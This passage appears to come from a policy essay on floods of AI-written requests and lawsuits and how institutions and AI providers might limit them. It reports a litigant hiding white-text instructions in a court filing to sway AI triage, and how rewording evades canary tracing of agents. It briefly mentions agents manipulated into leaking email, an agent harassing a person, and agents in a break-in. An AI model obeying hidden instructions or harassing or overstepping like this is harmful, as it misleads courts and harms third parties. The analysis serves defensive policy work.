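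Evidence of wrongful use comes mainly from appeals. The Ninth Circuit cancelled several orders, including De Long's, Ringgold's first one, the one from 2012 and the one that covered any complaint a woman might file. It also cancelled one against a man named Eugster that covered more kinds of claims than he had abused. The Ninth Circuit (2020) cancelled another because the judge had gone further than a magistrate judge recommended and had not explained why. In most of these cases, the judge had good reason to restrict the person but made the order too broad. Appeals can't show how common such mistakes are, because people who don't appeal, including those who don't know they can, stay under orders that no appeals court has reviewed.

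No one seems to have compared the income, race or sex of people under vexatious-litigant orders with that of other self-represented litigants. But California's five-case count plainly favours people who can afford lawyers, because it leaves out every case a lawyer handled. A man with lawyers could lose ten suits against the same neighbour and none of them would count. His lawyers might refuse to continue or face discipline, but he would not need a court's permission to file an eleventh.

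## Fees, limits, identity checks and AI triage at institutions

A court order against a named litigant usually comes after months of filings, and a judge has to justify it. Fees, caps, identity checks, forms and automatic sorting can work from the first request, and nobody has to decide who is abusing the system. But they burden people who have done nothing wrong.

### Fees

The largest experiment with charging people who used to pay little or nothing took place in American prisons. In 1995 prisoners brought about 40,000 new federal lawsuits, nearly a fifth of all federal civil cases, and fewer than 15 percent succeeded, as the law professor Margo Schlanger reports in *Inmate Litigation*. Congress responded in 1996 with the Prison Litigation Reform Act. The Act denies prisoners the fee waivers open to other poor litigants but lets them pay in instalments. Prisoners who have had three cases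 or appeals dismissed as frivolous, malicious or legally insufficient must pay in full in advance, unless they are in imminent danger of serious physical injury.

Filings fell almost immediately. In a later study, *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood* (2015), Schlanger counted 39,053 civil rights suits by prisoners in fiscal 1995 and 26,095 in 1997, a third fewer. The prison population kept growing, so the filing rate is a better measure of the change. It fell 58.7 percent, from 24.6 suits per 1,000 prisoners in 1995 to 10.2 in 2012.

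Prisoners' cases did slightly worse after the Act, though they should have done better if it had mainly put off people with weak claims. Schlanger counts settlements, wins and voluntary dismissals as successes, since plaintiffs often drop a case because they have settled it. By that measure, prisoners succeeded in 13.7 percent of the cases decided in 1995, 8.4 percent in 2006 and 11.1 percent in 2012. Her figures imply that successes fell by more than half, from about 5,350 in 1995 to 2,490 in 2012, while the number of decided cases fell by about 43 percent.

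This doesn't show that the fee itself screened out good claims, because Congress changed much else at the same time. Before suing, prisoners must now complete the prison's own grievance procedure, which is often complicated, and judges throw out cases over mistakes in it. The Act also limits damages and the fees that winning lawyers can recover. Between 1996 and 2000 the share of prisoners' cases without a lawyer rose from 83.3 to 95.6 percent. These changes made good cases harder to win, which could hide any improvement in the quality of the cases filed. Schlanger adds that some of the decline in success began before the Act.

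The effect also varied widely between states, though the federal fee was the same everywhere. Iowa's filing rate fell by 88 percent and California's by 5 percent, while New York's rose by 8 percent. Schlanger doesn't know why. So a package of hurdles can sharply reduce the number of lawsuits, but the size of the drop is hard to predict, and there is no sign here that the hurdles stopped weak lawsuits more than strong ones. Prison Policy Initiative's *Slamming the Courthouse Door*, an advocacy report calling for repeal, argues that the Act keeps violations out of public view without preventing them.

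The three-strikes rule addresses persistence more directly because it applies only to people who keep losing. But a prisoner with savings can keep suing after three strikes, and Schlanger's figures don't show how much of the fall in filings came from frequent filers.

Australia has recently debated a much smaller fee for information requests. It abolished application fees in 2010, and in September 2025 the government introduced a bill to bring them back. The government had not yet set the amount, but the states and territories that charge fees ask for about A$30 to A$58. The bill exempted requests for one's own personal information, which make up nearly three-quarters of all requests, and required waivers for people in financial hardship.

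According to a Parliament of Australia briefing on the bill, public servants spent over a million hours and A$86.2 million on 34,706 requests in 2023–24, or almost A$2,500 each. A fee of A$50 would have covered 2 percent of that, so it would have had to work by deterring requests. A sender would have paid A$2,000 for forty requests, which at the average cost would have taken the government about A$99,000 to answer. In evidence reported in Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, the Australian Lawyers Alliance objected that hostile governments and big companies would simply pay, while a small news outlet that makes a hundred requests a year might not be able to.

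The exemption would probably have covered most of the requests in the campaign that the government cited in support of the bill. A minister had said that AI bots were suspected of flooding agencies with anonymous requests. The Attorney-General then clarified that the online safety regulator, eSafety, had received nearly 600 requests in a short time from an automated generator. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, had built the generator, a web form that helped people ask for documents about their own names or social media accounts. Those are largely requests for personal information, which would have stayed free.

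The bill passed the lower house in November 2025 but not the Senate, which removed it from its agenda on March 5, 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025). Finance Minister Katy Gallagher said the government clearly lacked the support to pass it in that form (SBS, *Government's controversial freedom of information reforms dropped after broad opposition*). Schmitz and colleagues list reintroducing this fee among responses that appear effective, but the fee never took effect. The OAIC, which oversees the law, reported growing demand in its annual report in October 2026 (OAIC, 2026).

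A fee can also help the sender if the recipient has to pay it. Many American companies require customers and workers to settle disputes individually through private arbitration, and promise to pay most of the arbitration fees. Lawyers realised that they could file thousands of individual claims together and make the company pay thousands of fees before an arbitrator had looked at any of them. In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), a federal judge in California ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. The company's share of the opening fees was $1,900 per courier, about $9.5 million in total. Amazon stopped requiring its customers to arbitrate in 2021, after lawyers had filed about 75,000 claims. The American Arbitration Association, which administers many of these cases, has since introduced a flat opening fee for large batches of similar claims.

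These claimants were real people, and many had a plausible case and had signed away the right to sue as a group, so this was not harassment. But the pricing gave their lawyers leverage that had little to do with the merit of each claim. Here p was 1 and r was at least $1,900, so each extra claim added at least $1,900 to T. AI makes the claims cheaper to draft and the claimants easier to find. Legislators who want complaints to be free should therefore avoid charging the person complained about.

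### Caps and identity checks

Australia's bill also proposed a cap that would have let agencies refuse any request likely to take more than 40 hours. Some had taken more than 200. The cap would have most affected people who ask complicated questions for good reasons. Emily Mitchell, an investigative researcher, told the Senate committee that many of her inquiries would have exceeded it, including one into hundreds of incidents in immigration detention. The Law Council of Australia pointed out that an agency with badly organised records would reach 40 hours sooner, so the cap could reward poor record-keeping.

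As with court filings, an office that limits the size of each request also needs to limit the number, and to do that it must know who is asking. If it allows ten requests per person, someone with forty requests needs only four names, and he can easily make them up if the office doesn't check identities.

Australian law lets people make requests anonymously or under a false name, which can make it hard for agencies to prove that abusive requests came from the same person. The Australian Public Service Commission told senators that without such proof, an agency can't have someone declared vexatious. Schmitz and colleagues report that Japanese authorities tried a cruder way of identifying senders, blocking submissions by internet address, when a public consultation received a large number of AI-written comments. But an office or household may share an address, and one person can use several.

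The Australian bill would have required a full name on every request, which is a weak check because anyone can type a false one. It even exempted false names from the usual law against misleading the government. It would have required proof of identity mainly from people seeking personal or business information. The government then softened the bill to let people request other kinds of documents on behalf of someone unnamed. The change was meant for journalists, community groups and whistleblowers, but an agency's most persistent correspondent could also have used it by asking through a friend.

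Reliable digital identity would make a cap much harder to evade. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding it to the most exposed services, where software could then enforce a limit per person. It would also help honest applicants, since the office could fill in details it already holds. More than 100 jurisdictions have some such system, but quality varies greatly.

Identity checks don't reduce the work in each request. South Korea has a mandatory digital identity system, yet Schmitz and colleagues recorded online civil claims there becoming more complex. A check alone also doesn't stop someone from filing under his own name or through an AI agent he has authorised. Checks help mainly by making caps and court orders enforceable.

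Identity checks first burden people who can't easily prove who they are. Joseph Riggs, who was living in a tent when a stranger challenged his voter registration, already had trouble proving that he had an address. Others can prove their identity but have good reason not to. The Australian Council of Social Service cited Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments, many of which people did not owe. The council doubted that an official whose internal warnings had failed would request documents under their own name. The Attorney-General's Department replied that a separate law protects whistleblowers and that the government was working to strengthen it. That may not reassure an official who expects quieter reprisals, such as a missed promotion.

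Identity checks sometimes protect the people targeted. The Department of Home Affairs cited an abusive former partner who asks for someone's personal file. Services Australia, which pays benefits, described requests containing threats of violence and the stalking of officers and their families. As a compromise, the main public service union proposed stricter checks on requests for personal information and staff discretion over the rest. This seems sensible because the stricter checks would apply where a false identity could do another person the most harm.

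Another approach is to ask whether a person sent the request. An Australian official told the committee that, after automated requests overwhelmed election workers, Washington State changed its law to let agencies refuse requests they believe a bot generated. Such a rule works against crude mass mailing, but it works less well now that someone with poor literacy may have an agent send a single sensible request, which may look much like one from a campaign. Schmitz and colleagues note that puzzles meant to tell people from machines are failing too.

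### Structured forms

Most of the services that Schmitz and colleagues studied accept free text, often of any length. A form replaces the open box with fields for a date, a reference number, the decision at issue and a short explanation. The office then knows where to look, and software can check some answers without staff. South Korea, for example, introduced a service that checks whether case numbers are genuine. In the parish council example, a field for related requests would have shown the clerk at once that the fourteenth letter belonged with the first thirteen.

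In the fuller formula, T = n·(c + p·r), a form lowers c, the effort of sorting each item, and also lowers r somewhat because the answers are shorter. But it may raise n, the number of items. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent. Most of the extra reports were presumably about real potholes and broken streetlights, but the city still had to deal with them.

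Length limits help most when individual requests are getting longer. They are hardest on people whose problem doesn't fit the fields, such as a tenant with three connected complaints about two landlords. Forms also confuse some people, who may give up.

Requiring a form stops a determined sender only from writing at length, because an agent can fill one in within seconds. Some institutions can't require a form. In a US federal court, for example, a litigant could ignore the form and still get a 100-page motion onto the docket.

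### AI triage

AI triage uses software to read incoming requests, sort them by subject, urgency or likely merit, and sometimes draft replies. Of these measures, only AI triage reduces the work of answering without asking anything more of the person who writes. If a tool summarised each letter from the resident's agent, matched it to the earlier ones and drafted a reply, the parish clerk might spend one hour on each instead of three. Thirteen requests would then take her 13 hours instead of 39.

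How much time she saves depends on how much checking the drafts need. The drafts also don't stop the sender from tripling his requests, which could use up the hours she saved.

The greater danger is that a tool turns away people with good claims. Suppose an office receives 1,000 requests, of which 40 are abusive, and a tool catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 36 abusive requests and 48 honest ones, so 57 percent of the flagged requests are honest. These rates are invented, but the result is typical when abuse is rare. An official could review the 84 flagged requests instead of all 1,000, but if the office rejects them automatically, it turns away 48 honest people, some of whom will not try again.

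Software is better suited to collecting a sender's history than to judging a single document. It can find earlier requests and show which questions the office has already answered. Offices could also let software grant routine requests and leave refusals to people. Wrongly granting a request for allotment rules does little damage, and many countries legally restrict automated decisions.

In 21 of the 84 services, governments brought in AI tools in response to the surge. Brazil uses them to detect fake medical certificates, and British planning authorities use them to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of public comments. Nearly all of these tools handle only one step of the process. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well the tools worked or how many honest people they flagged.

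### Instructions hidden in a court filing

Senders can also try to influence the AI that does the triage. Matthew Elliott was suing New York Bariatric Group, a weight-loss surgery company, in a Connecticut court without a lawyer. After the chief clerk denied his request for a default against the company, he filed another motion for one on July 24, 2026. It contained instructions in tiny white letters for any AI model that read the file to agree with the motion and work towards reversing the clerk's decision. Computer scientists call this prompt injection.

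The scheme failed because a person read the filings. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white spaces in the paper copies, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). He ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned against concealed text. Elliott hid more text in his next filing and again on the morning of the hearing, this time jokes and a link to a cartoon.

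Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's decision. Elliott, the plaintiff, said he had been auditing the court's AI systems because some orders consisted only of the word "DENIED" and he wanted to know whether anyone had read his motions. The judge did not believe him, and the jokes make his explanation hard to believe. But his complaint about unexplained rulings is familiar, and it supports the worry that such rulings provoke more filings.

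The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect, but Spader still punished the attempt. On August 6 he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically. He called this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct" and said it would not stop Elliott from pursuing his case. The sanction suits the offence because a printed page can't carry text that only a machine can read. Elliott may still use AI to prepare his filings if he checks the results.

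Bush and Gray think this was the first American sanction for such an attack on a court. Earlier that year, a Brazilian labour court had fined lawyers for the same thing, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026).

Elliott defended himself to Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, by arguing that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or it did and his audit would have succeeded. He left out the harmful possibility that the software would follow the instruction and a busy clerk would rely on its summary. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, had warned a year earlier that invisible text might bias a summary or "nudge a triage system". Techdirt reports that when lawyers tested hidden instructions on several AI models, some models detected them quickly and others did not.

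Opponents run the same risk as courts. If the former catering partner asks a chatbot to summarise forty motions, a hidden instruction could make it play down the one she must answer. She or a court can remove most hidden text by giving the software only an image of each page. That doesn't help with visible text written to influence the software. A sender could have his own AI reword a complaint until it sounded urgent enough to reach the top of the pile, just as spammers send variants of a message to get past filters. To catch this, the institution would need people to read a sample of what the tool had ranked high and low.

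### What governments have done

In 56 percent of the 84 services, officials responded to the surge, usually with something small or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 25 percent, added friction in 17 percent and made small changes to the service in 15 percent.

Schmitz and colleagues expect friction, such as fees and access limits, to become the default when a surge gets worse. A fee needs only a payment system, and an office can often restrict access within days. Redesigning a service can take years because it requires money, cooperation between agencies and sometimes new legislation, and an overwhelmed office can't wait that long. Schmitz and colleagues think friction would probably stop most surges, because it has before. But it deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and it can undo the improvements in access that AI brings.

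They advise governments to prepare early by identifying services, such as courts and tax offices, where a successful request is worth money and the difficulty of making one has so far kept demand down. Governments should then improve identity systems for those services and find out which measures the law allows. In many places, for example, it is illegal to charge people for applying for welfare.

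The prison figures support the worry about access, since the number of lawsuits fell sharply and the remaining ones were no more successful. But the argument that friction works is based on earlier surges, which came mostly from large numbers of people. Schmitz and colleagues concede that friction may not deter adversarial senders. The prisoner with savings, the company paying A$50 and the angry former business partner can all afford a fee.

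Friction does less harm when it applies to whoever profits from volume. In the Netherlands, middlemen were filing objections to property valuations on behalf of owners. A narrow reform stopped the middlemen from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, but owners could still object. Such a rule has no effect on people acting out of a grudge, because they don't expect to be paid.

Most of these measures protect the institution better than an individual target. A regulator that processes complaints twice as fast can also contact the accused doctor twice as fast, and a court that rules more quickly lets the next motion arrive sooner. The doctor gains only if the regulator rejects bad complaints before contacting her, or if fewer arrive. In the table, "target" means a person like her, outside the institution. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has compared these measures directly.

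| Measure | Speed | Effect on one determined sender | Effect on honest users | Protection of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per request | Fast, unless it needs a new law | Weak if he has money or qualifies for an exemption | Deters poor people and frequent researchers | Only if he files less |
| Cap on number | Fast | Strong if the institution knows who he is | Small for most people, serious for those with many good claims | Good |
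| Cap on size | Fast | Weak alone, because he can split requests | Blocks some complex but valuable requests | Slight |
| Identity check | Fast for a name, slow for digital identity | Doesn't stop him, but makes caps and orders enforceable | Excludes some people without documents and exposes whistleblowers | Moderate, mainly by keeping him from her records |
| Structured form | Slow if it requires redesign | Limits length but not number | Easier for most, harder for unusual problems | Slight |
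| AI triage | Fast for one-step tools, slow for whole processes | Finds repeats, but he can adapt his wording | Faster answers, with some wrong rejections | Good only if it helps staff reject requests before they reach her |

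## Limits on agents and the duties of their providers and operators

All the measures in that table take effect once a request arrives. An agent's operator (the person or firm that runs it) and its provider (the company that supplies the AI model) could keep some requests from being sent. That would matter most to private people like Shambaugh.

### Why checking each message fails

A model can refuse to write a threat, but the sender in the catering dispute never asks for one. He asks for a courteous motion seeking his former partner's repair receipts, which a lawyer might well have written. He then asks for a motion for more time, and then for one disputing an invoice. The harm comes from the number of motions, so someone who reviewed each of the forty separately would have no reason to object to any of them.

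A stricter check on each draft wouldn't help much. If it blocks 1 percent of polite legal drafts, the chance that it blocks at least one of forty motions is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 percent. But the sender can ask for another version, and an honest litigant with forty good motions runs the same risk of being blocked. The sender's stated purpose isn't a reliable clue either. He might tell the model that he wants to bankrupt his target, but a careful sender would keep that to himself, and a sincere litigant who can't stop has no such purpose.

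Judges recognise a campaign by reading the whole docket. To do the same, an agent's operator would need a record of everything the agent has sent to one recipient.

### Safeguards that look at the total

A useful record gives the date, subject and channel of each contact, including phone calls, and any answer. All of a sender's agents have to share the record, or ten agents could each send four messages without any of them seeming persistent. But the operator then keeps a file on someone who never agreed to it. To limit the intrusion, he could store only her address, the dates and whether she has refused.

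The simplest use of such a record is to stop when the recipient declines. "Please don't write to me about the equipment again" is clear, but "not now" is less so, and a mother who refuses emails about the house may still want to hear that her child has a fever. Operators have good reason to make their agents ignore instructions from strangers, since strangers talked the agents in *Agents of Chaos* into handing over other people's email. Requests to stop should be an exception, because a false one usually does little harm; it only leaves a message unsent. If the recipient owes the sender an answer, though, the agent should pass the refusal to its user instead of dropping the matter.

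Requiring human approval before a legal filing keeps a forgotten agent from filing overnight and ensures that somebody takes responsibility for each document. It does little against a deliberate sender, since the $5 a motion assumed in the catering dispute already includes the cost of his approval. Approval would do more if the screen also showed him the record, for example, that this is his twenty-first motion and that the judge has rejected its main argument three times. That might stop a sincere litigant, who may never have seen his filings listed together.

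Providers could also look for several accounts writing about the same person. This might expose a sender who divides a campaign among false names, but it would also flag forty parents with separate complaints about one head teacher, so a match would have to lead to human review, not an automatic block. The method would also require searching users' conversations for people's names, and it would miss accounts at other companies.

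### A contact limit and the patient it would stop

Suppose an agent may contact one recipient about one matter at most twice in any seven days, and at most five times in total without a reply. Emails, calls and web forms all count. The count restarts when the recipient replies, but the agent must stop if the recipient refuses.

For the agent that emails someone every half hour, the limit cuts 336 messages a week to two. The catering partner would get five emails instead of twenty-three if she answered none of them. The limit would not reduce the eleven motions unless the operator counted court filings too.

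Suppose a patient's insurer must approve an operation booked for day 21. Her agent submits the request on day 1, calls on days 3 and 10, and emails on days 8 and 15, but the insurer sends only automatic acknowledgements. On day 17, the limit blocks another call. The patient has run out of contacts because the insurer ignored her, and an insurer that understood the rule could save money by ignoring everyone.

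If automatic acknowledgements counted as replies, she could continue, but so could anyone whose target had switched on an out-of-office message. Lifting the limit for all organisations would leave the parish clerk unprotected. A better exception would let an agent keep asking until the recipient has made the decision it owes. This would still protect the clerk, who answered the resident's requests, but would let the agent keep calling the insurer, which hasn't decided.

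Software would sometimes misjudge what a recipient owes, and the sincere litigant will always say he is still waiting for a proper answer. So an agent that reaches the limit should tell its user and suggest other routes, such as an appeal or a complaint to the insurance regulator. The patient could also make the sixth call herself. A hostile sender could do the same, but he would have to do the work by hand again.

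### Putting a price on attention

The number five in this example is arbitrary. Recent research on agents that ask their users questions suggests how to calculate a better one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several agents. An agent that lacks a fact can search old records, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. The model assigns separate costs to each period of delay, each search, each question and each answer. If an agent finds the fact itself and withdraws its question, the only cost to the person is the interruption.

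Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each task separately is always best, because the tasks' questions compete for the same person's time. Checking messages one at a time misses cumulative harm for much the same reason. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost averaged 0.07 percent above the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent below that of three standard rules for when to ask.

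These results concern the agents' own overseer, not strangers. The overseer loses time to interruptions but gets the finished work, so it is in his interest to use an agent that takes his time into account. A stranger gets nothing in return, and the sender has no reason to consider her time unless someone makes him.

Part of the mathematics can still help with strangers. In the model, each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, because the fact may not be in the records at all. Similarly, each unanswered email makes a reply to the next less likely, because the recipient may not be willing to reply. Suppose there is an even chance that an editor is willing to reply and, if he is, an even chance that he answers any one email. The first email then has a 25 percent chance of an answer. If the earlier emails go unanswered, the chance falls to 17 percent for the second, 10 percent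 for the third and less than 6 percent for the fourth. If an answer is worth $120 to the sender and each email costs one cent, the sender gains by sending up to thirteen. If the sender's agent also counts $10 of the editor's time as a cost of each email, it stops after three.

Applying this calculation to court filings would go too far. An average motion in the catering dispute costs the target $450. At that cost, an agent that counted the other side's costs in full would refuse to file a tenant's motion with a 70 percent chance of winning $300. Courts let people impose such costs so that they can enforce small rights. The calculation works better for unsolicited messages than for lawsuits or information requests.

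### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, prohibit using the company's services for threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation or spam. They also prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as law, insurance and essential government services. These include "submissions" that materially affect a person's rights. This seems to forbid an agent from filing motions unsupervised, but the former caterer, who approves each draft, would comply.

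Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids harassing or bullying people, coordinating the harassment of an individual, spamming, and using several accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists spamming government services and reporting people in bulk through abuse-reporting systems as examples of "scaled abuse". Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, so an operator is responsible even for messages he never read. It also requires consumer-facing agents to tell the people they communicate with that they are AI, which would spare some targets the fear that a person is obsessed with them.

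Anthropic requires a qualified person to review legal documents prepared with its AI model, Claude, before an individual signs or files them. The rule appears to be aimed at businesses that advise others. If it were applied to people who write their own motions because they can't afford a lawyer, it could require them to find one anyway.

Neither company's usage policy says how many messages amount to harassment, so much depends on how the models respond when asked to send yet another polite request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a new version of the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, organised around five values. Two of them bear on third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable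 consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected. A model that applied both values would have reason to object to sending a fortieth email if it knew about the earlier ones.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI already aimed to prevent serious harm "to users or others". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The resident's courteous fourteenth request to the parish clerk would be a difficult case.

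The Spec also sets out who may direct the model. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. This order doesn't include the person receiving the emails. If she asks the agent to stop, her request apparently counts only as far as the model gives weight to harm and care.

Anthropic gives its models similar guidance in a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. The comparison works less well for cheap persistence, because safety codes specify how much weight a floor must bear, but there is no agreed limit on how many motions one person should have to answer.

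Written guidance is weak evidence of what agents do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, says that by OpenAI's own account its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Neither company's usage policy gives a rate at which agents refuse or abandon harassing tasks, and *Agents of Chaos* didn't measure one. A good test would give an agent forty acceptable tasks aimed at one person, have that person refuse partway through, and record when the agent stops. Asking a model for a single abusive message wouldn't measure this. The test would also need to include patients whose insurers don't reply, to count how many honest users the agent wrongly stops.

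### Tracing an agent to its operator

An operator who runs free software such as OpenClaw can remove a contact limit, and someone then has to find him. The target sees the messages but not the account behind them, while the provider has a record of the account but doesn't see what the agent does with the model's output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the messages to the account with canaries, which are distinctive pieces of content planted for the agent to read.

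The target reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body sends the agent a reply containing, for example, an invented reference code. The agent's software passes the reply to the provider's model, so the provider's logs record the code with the account the agent uses. The authorised body gives the code and the time of the reply to each participating provider, which searches only the sessions active around then. A provider that finds a match can warn the account holder, suspend the account, or hand over the account details under legal process.

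Planting a code takes little effort and is accurate against a careless operator. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in conversations, but web agents that strip or summarise pages sometimes lost the codes planted there. A deliberate operator can destroy an exact code by having other software reword each message before the provider receives it. Against such operators, the researchers use traits that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or writing habits. No single trait is distinctive, so they plant a random combination and keep it secret.

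They tested this on 200,000 synthetic conversations with a list of 30 writing traits. When they planted five traits and counted any conversation with at least three as a match, they found 96.4 percent of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 percent of the unmarked ones. Rewording every message cut the detection rate to 83.1 percent. An operator who knew the full list and rewrote each trait he found could cut it to 19.2 percent. When they planted nine traits, they still found 84.7 percent of the marked conversations after the same attack. The rewriting also made the agent worse at its job, because it more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers.

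Even with a false-match rate of 1.5 percent, a provider that searches 10,000 active conversations will match 150 innocent ones. Requiring six of the nine traits cuts the rate to 0.2 percent, which still leaves 20 false matches, and finds 79 percent of the marked conversations.

Persistent senders are easier to trace because each new message gives the authorised body another chance to reply. Suppose it plants a fresh set of five traits in each of three replies, and the provider considers only accounts that match all three times. If the errors are independent, the expected number of innocent accounts that match is 10,000 × 0.015³, or about 0.03, and the provider still finds the right account about 90 percent of the time. Real errors wouldn't be fully independent, because one person's chats tend to resemble each other. Results may also differ for real conversations, because a small language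 model wrote the ones in the test.

The method fails if the operator runs the model on his own computer. Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators depend on providers for the strongest models, but this is more convincing for hacking than for harassment, since writing a courteous email doesn't require the strongest model. The method also fails if the agent never reads replies or if no provider has kept the logs. A match identifies only an account, which the operator may have opened under a false name.

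The provider searches its own logs, so the authorised body doesn't see unrelated conversations. But those logs must link what people write to their accounts, and a search that can identify stalkers can also identify whistleblowers who use agents to send complaints. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised parties, record each request, and review each match before acting on it. However, their examples of authorised parties include platforms and infrastructure companies, which might themselves be the subject of the complaints.

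### Who is responsible in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Tracing can identify the operator, but it doesn't settle whether the provider shares the blame. Nippon Life raised that question when it sued OpenAI over Dela Torre's filings, making three claims under Illinois law.

The first claim is interference with a contract, which requires Nippon Life to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew because she described the settlement to ChatGPT, and induced the breach because ChatGPT supplied the arguments and the draft motion. It adds that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged.

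The second claim is that OpenAI aided an abuse of process, meaning the use of court procedures for a purpose they weren't designed for. This claim is the closest to the problem of cheap persistence. Nippon Life says Dela Torre filed to take revenge, and it cites older cases in which courts held people liable for advising or taking part in someone else's abuse. But those people presumably had some idea of the litigant's purpose, whereas Dela Torre may have told ChatGPT only that she had a grievance.

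The third is practising law without a licence. Kalish thinks the case would be easy if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same help. He also points out that Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which looks like the obvious fit, but the insurer sued under an older statute written for individuals.

If the licensing claim succeeded, it would do little to limit persistence, because writing one excellent motion without a licence breaks the rule just as writing forty bad ones does. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, quotes the lawyer Eran Kahana, who says that what matters is what a system "is built to refuse" and that OpenAI built in no such refusals. She also quotes the law professor Jonah Perlin, who thinks that AI on balance gives people access to the legal system they would not otherwise have. A model that refused all personal legal help would satisfy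 Kahana's test but take that access away.

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to end the case. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), it argued that the insurer should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT. In a passage Kalish quotes, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent". OpenAI describes the chatbot as a program that predicts the next words from patterns in text.

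The insurer answered that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI showed intent in how it trained the model and knew of the chats through its monitoring. It also cites legal scholars who argue that AI agents show signs the law usually associates with intent, such as persisting, adapting and planning without human correction. OpenAI replied that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. The insurer then pointed to OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and willing to go to extreme lengths. Kalish agrees that this description is hard to reconcile with the picture of a mere word predictor.

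The argument that persistence counts as intent has some force for agents that act on their own, but it fits this case poorly because Dela Torre was the one who persisted. As far as the complaint shows, ChatGPT wrote when she asked it to, and she decided to file. An agent left running for days, like the one that attacked Shambaugh, would be a much better test of the argument.

Courts also can't safely assume that a company knows whatever its users type, because that would give providers a strong reason to monitor every conversation and refuse anyone who mentions a settlement. Under a narrower duty, the target could send the provider the court record and the rulings against the user, and the provider would be responsible only if it then did nothing. But an insurer with good lawyers could use such notices to deprive a self-represented opponent of her only help, so the provider should act only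 on a judge's finding of abuse, not on the target's word.

Nippon Life asks the judge to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and, more broadly, from practising law in Illinois at all. The broader order could affect every self-represented person in the state who uses ChatGPT. The narrower one would still restrict Dela Torre, even though she is not a party to the case, and she could switch to another company's chatbot the same day. The case was still undecided on October 9, 2026.

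### What the safeguards lack beside a court order

When the appeals court cancelled the order against De Long, it required judges to give notice, compile a record and keep the restriction narrow. De Long could challenge the order because he had a right to appeal. The table compares the safeguards with those requirements. Its entries are judgements about how each safeguard would work if a company built it sensibly.

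| Safeguard | Notice to the sender | Cumulative record | Narrow | Way to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact limit | Yes, if the agent explains why it stopped | Yes, for one operator's agents | Yes, one recipient and one matter | The user can make contact himself |
| Stop after a refusal | Yes, if the agent passes it on | Needs only the refusal | Yes, if it covers only the subject refused | The user can make contact himself |
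| Approval of legal filings | Yes | Only if the screen shows earlier filings | No, it covers everyone who files | Hardly needed, since it blocks nothing |
| Search for linked accounts | Seldom before the search | Yes, within one provider | Depends on the reviewer | Only if the provider offers one |
| Suspending the account | The provider may warn first | Depends on the reviewer | No, it ends every use of the service | OpenAI accepts appeals |
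| Tracing | No, the provider keeps the request secret | One exchange at a time, unless repeated | Yes, if reviewers rule out false matches | After the match, before any penalty |

Suspension is the broadest penalty. It stops a man from using his account to harass his former partner, but also from using it to write a job application or answer her court motions. Anthropic lists milder steps, such as warnings and limits on use. Blocking messages and filings aimed at one person would fit the harm even better, but a provider can reliably enforce such a block only where it also runs the software that sends them.

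Tracing has to be secret at first, because a sender who knew about it would change his methods, but that doesn't justify punishing him without a hearing. Once a provider has a match, it could notify him and let him answer before it closes the account or gives out his name, except where a delay would put someone in danger.

Targets have less recourse with providers than in court. OpenAI lets users appeal enforcement decisions they think are wrong and offers a way to report misuse, but it doesn't promise in its usage policies to tell people who report misuse what happened. In court, the catering partner could ask for an order, read the judge's reasons and appeal if she lost. If she reports her former partner to an AI company, she may have to infer the result from whether the emails stop.
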